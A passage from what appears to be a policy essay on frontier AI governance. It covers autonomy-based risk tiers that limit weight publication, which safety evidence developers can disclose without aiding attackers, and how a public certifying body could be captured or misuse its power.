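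Taking the highest rating is cautious, but it could restrict fairly ordinary software. A coding assistant with modest abilities might score three for autonomy because it works for hours on other people's systems. Toh and Jain say this would push it towards the frontier tier, where its developer couldn't publish the weights.

The scheme would stop a closed developer from choosing who uses its model, but it would protect much of the developer's market. The developer would still earn money from its frontier model, and no other company could host a competing frontier model from published weights. National bodies also can't control what a developer publishes in another country. If China let its companies release frontier weights, American restrictions would mostly bind American developers.

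### What disclosure can give away

Companies can reasonably object to publishing all their evidence. Attackers can learn where to look from a detailed report on an unrepaired flaw, and what to try from an account of how testers got past a safeguard.

But much of the useful evidence wouldn't help an attacker. A developer can publish its false-alarm rate, the number of attempts, the cost of each search and the results of older models on the same tasks without describing any flaws. An evaluator can check the details of the flaws privately, and the developer can publish them once users have installed the fixes. It is harder to avoid redacting training methods, because the information that would help an outsider judge the risk may be the same information another developer would copy.

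Moving decisions to a public body doesn't guarantee independence. A body that certifies frontier models would depend heavily on information from the companies it oversees, and would probably recruit from them too. Closed developers would press it to keep weights private, while chipmakers and cloud companies would press for more releases.

Governments can also misuse the power without being captured. The Commerce Department didn't publish its reasons for the June order that took Fable and Mythos 5 offline, so its judgment was even harder for outsiders to check than Anthropic's was in April. A public body would need to explain its decisions and review them by a fixed date. It would also need one group to choose the users and another to test the claim of danger, which would make it harder for companies to get a favourable result by influencing one office.
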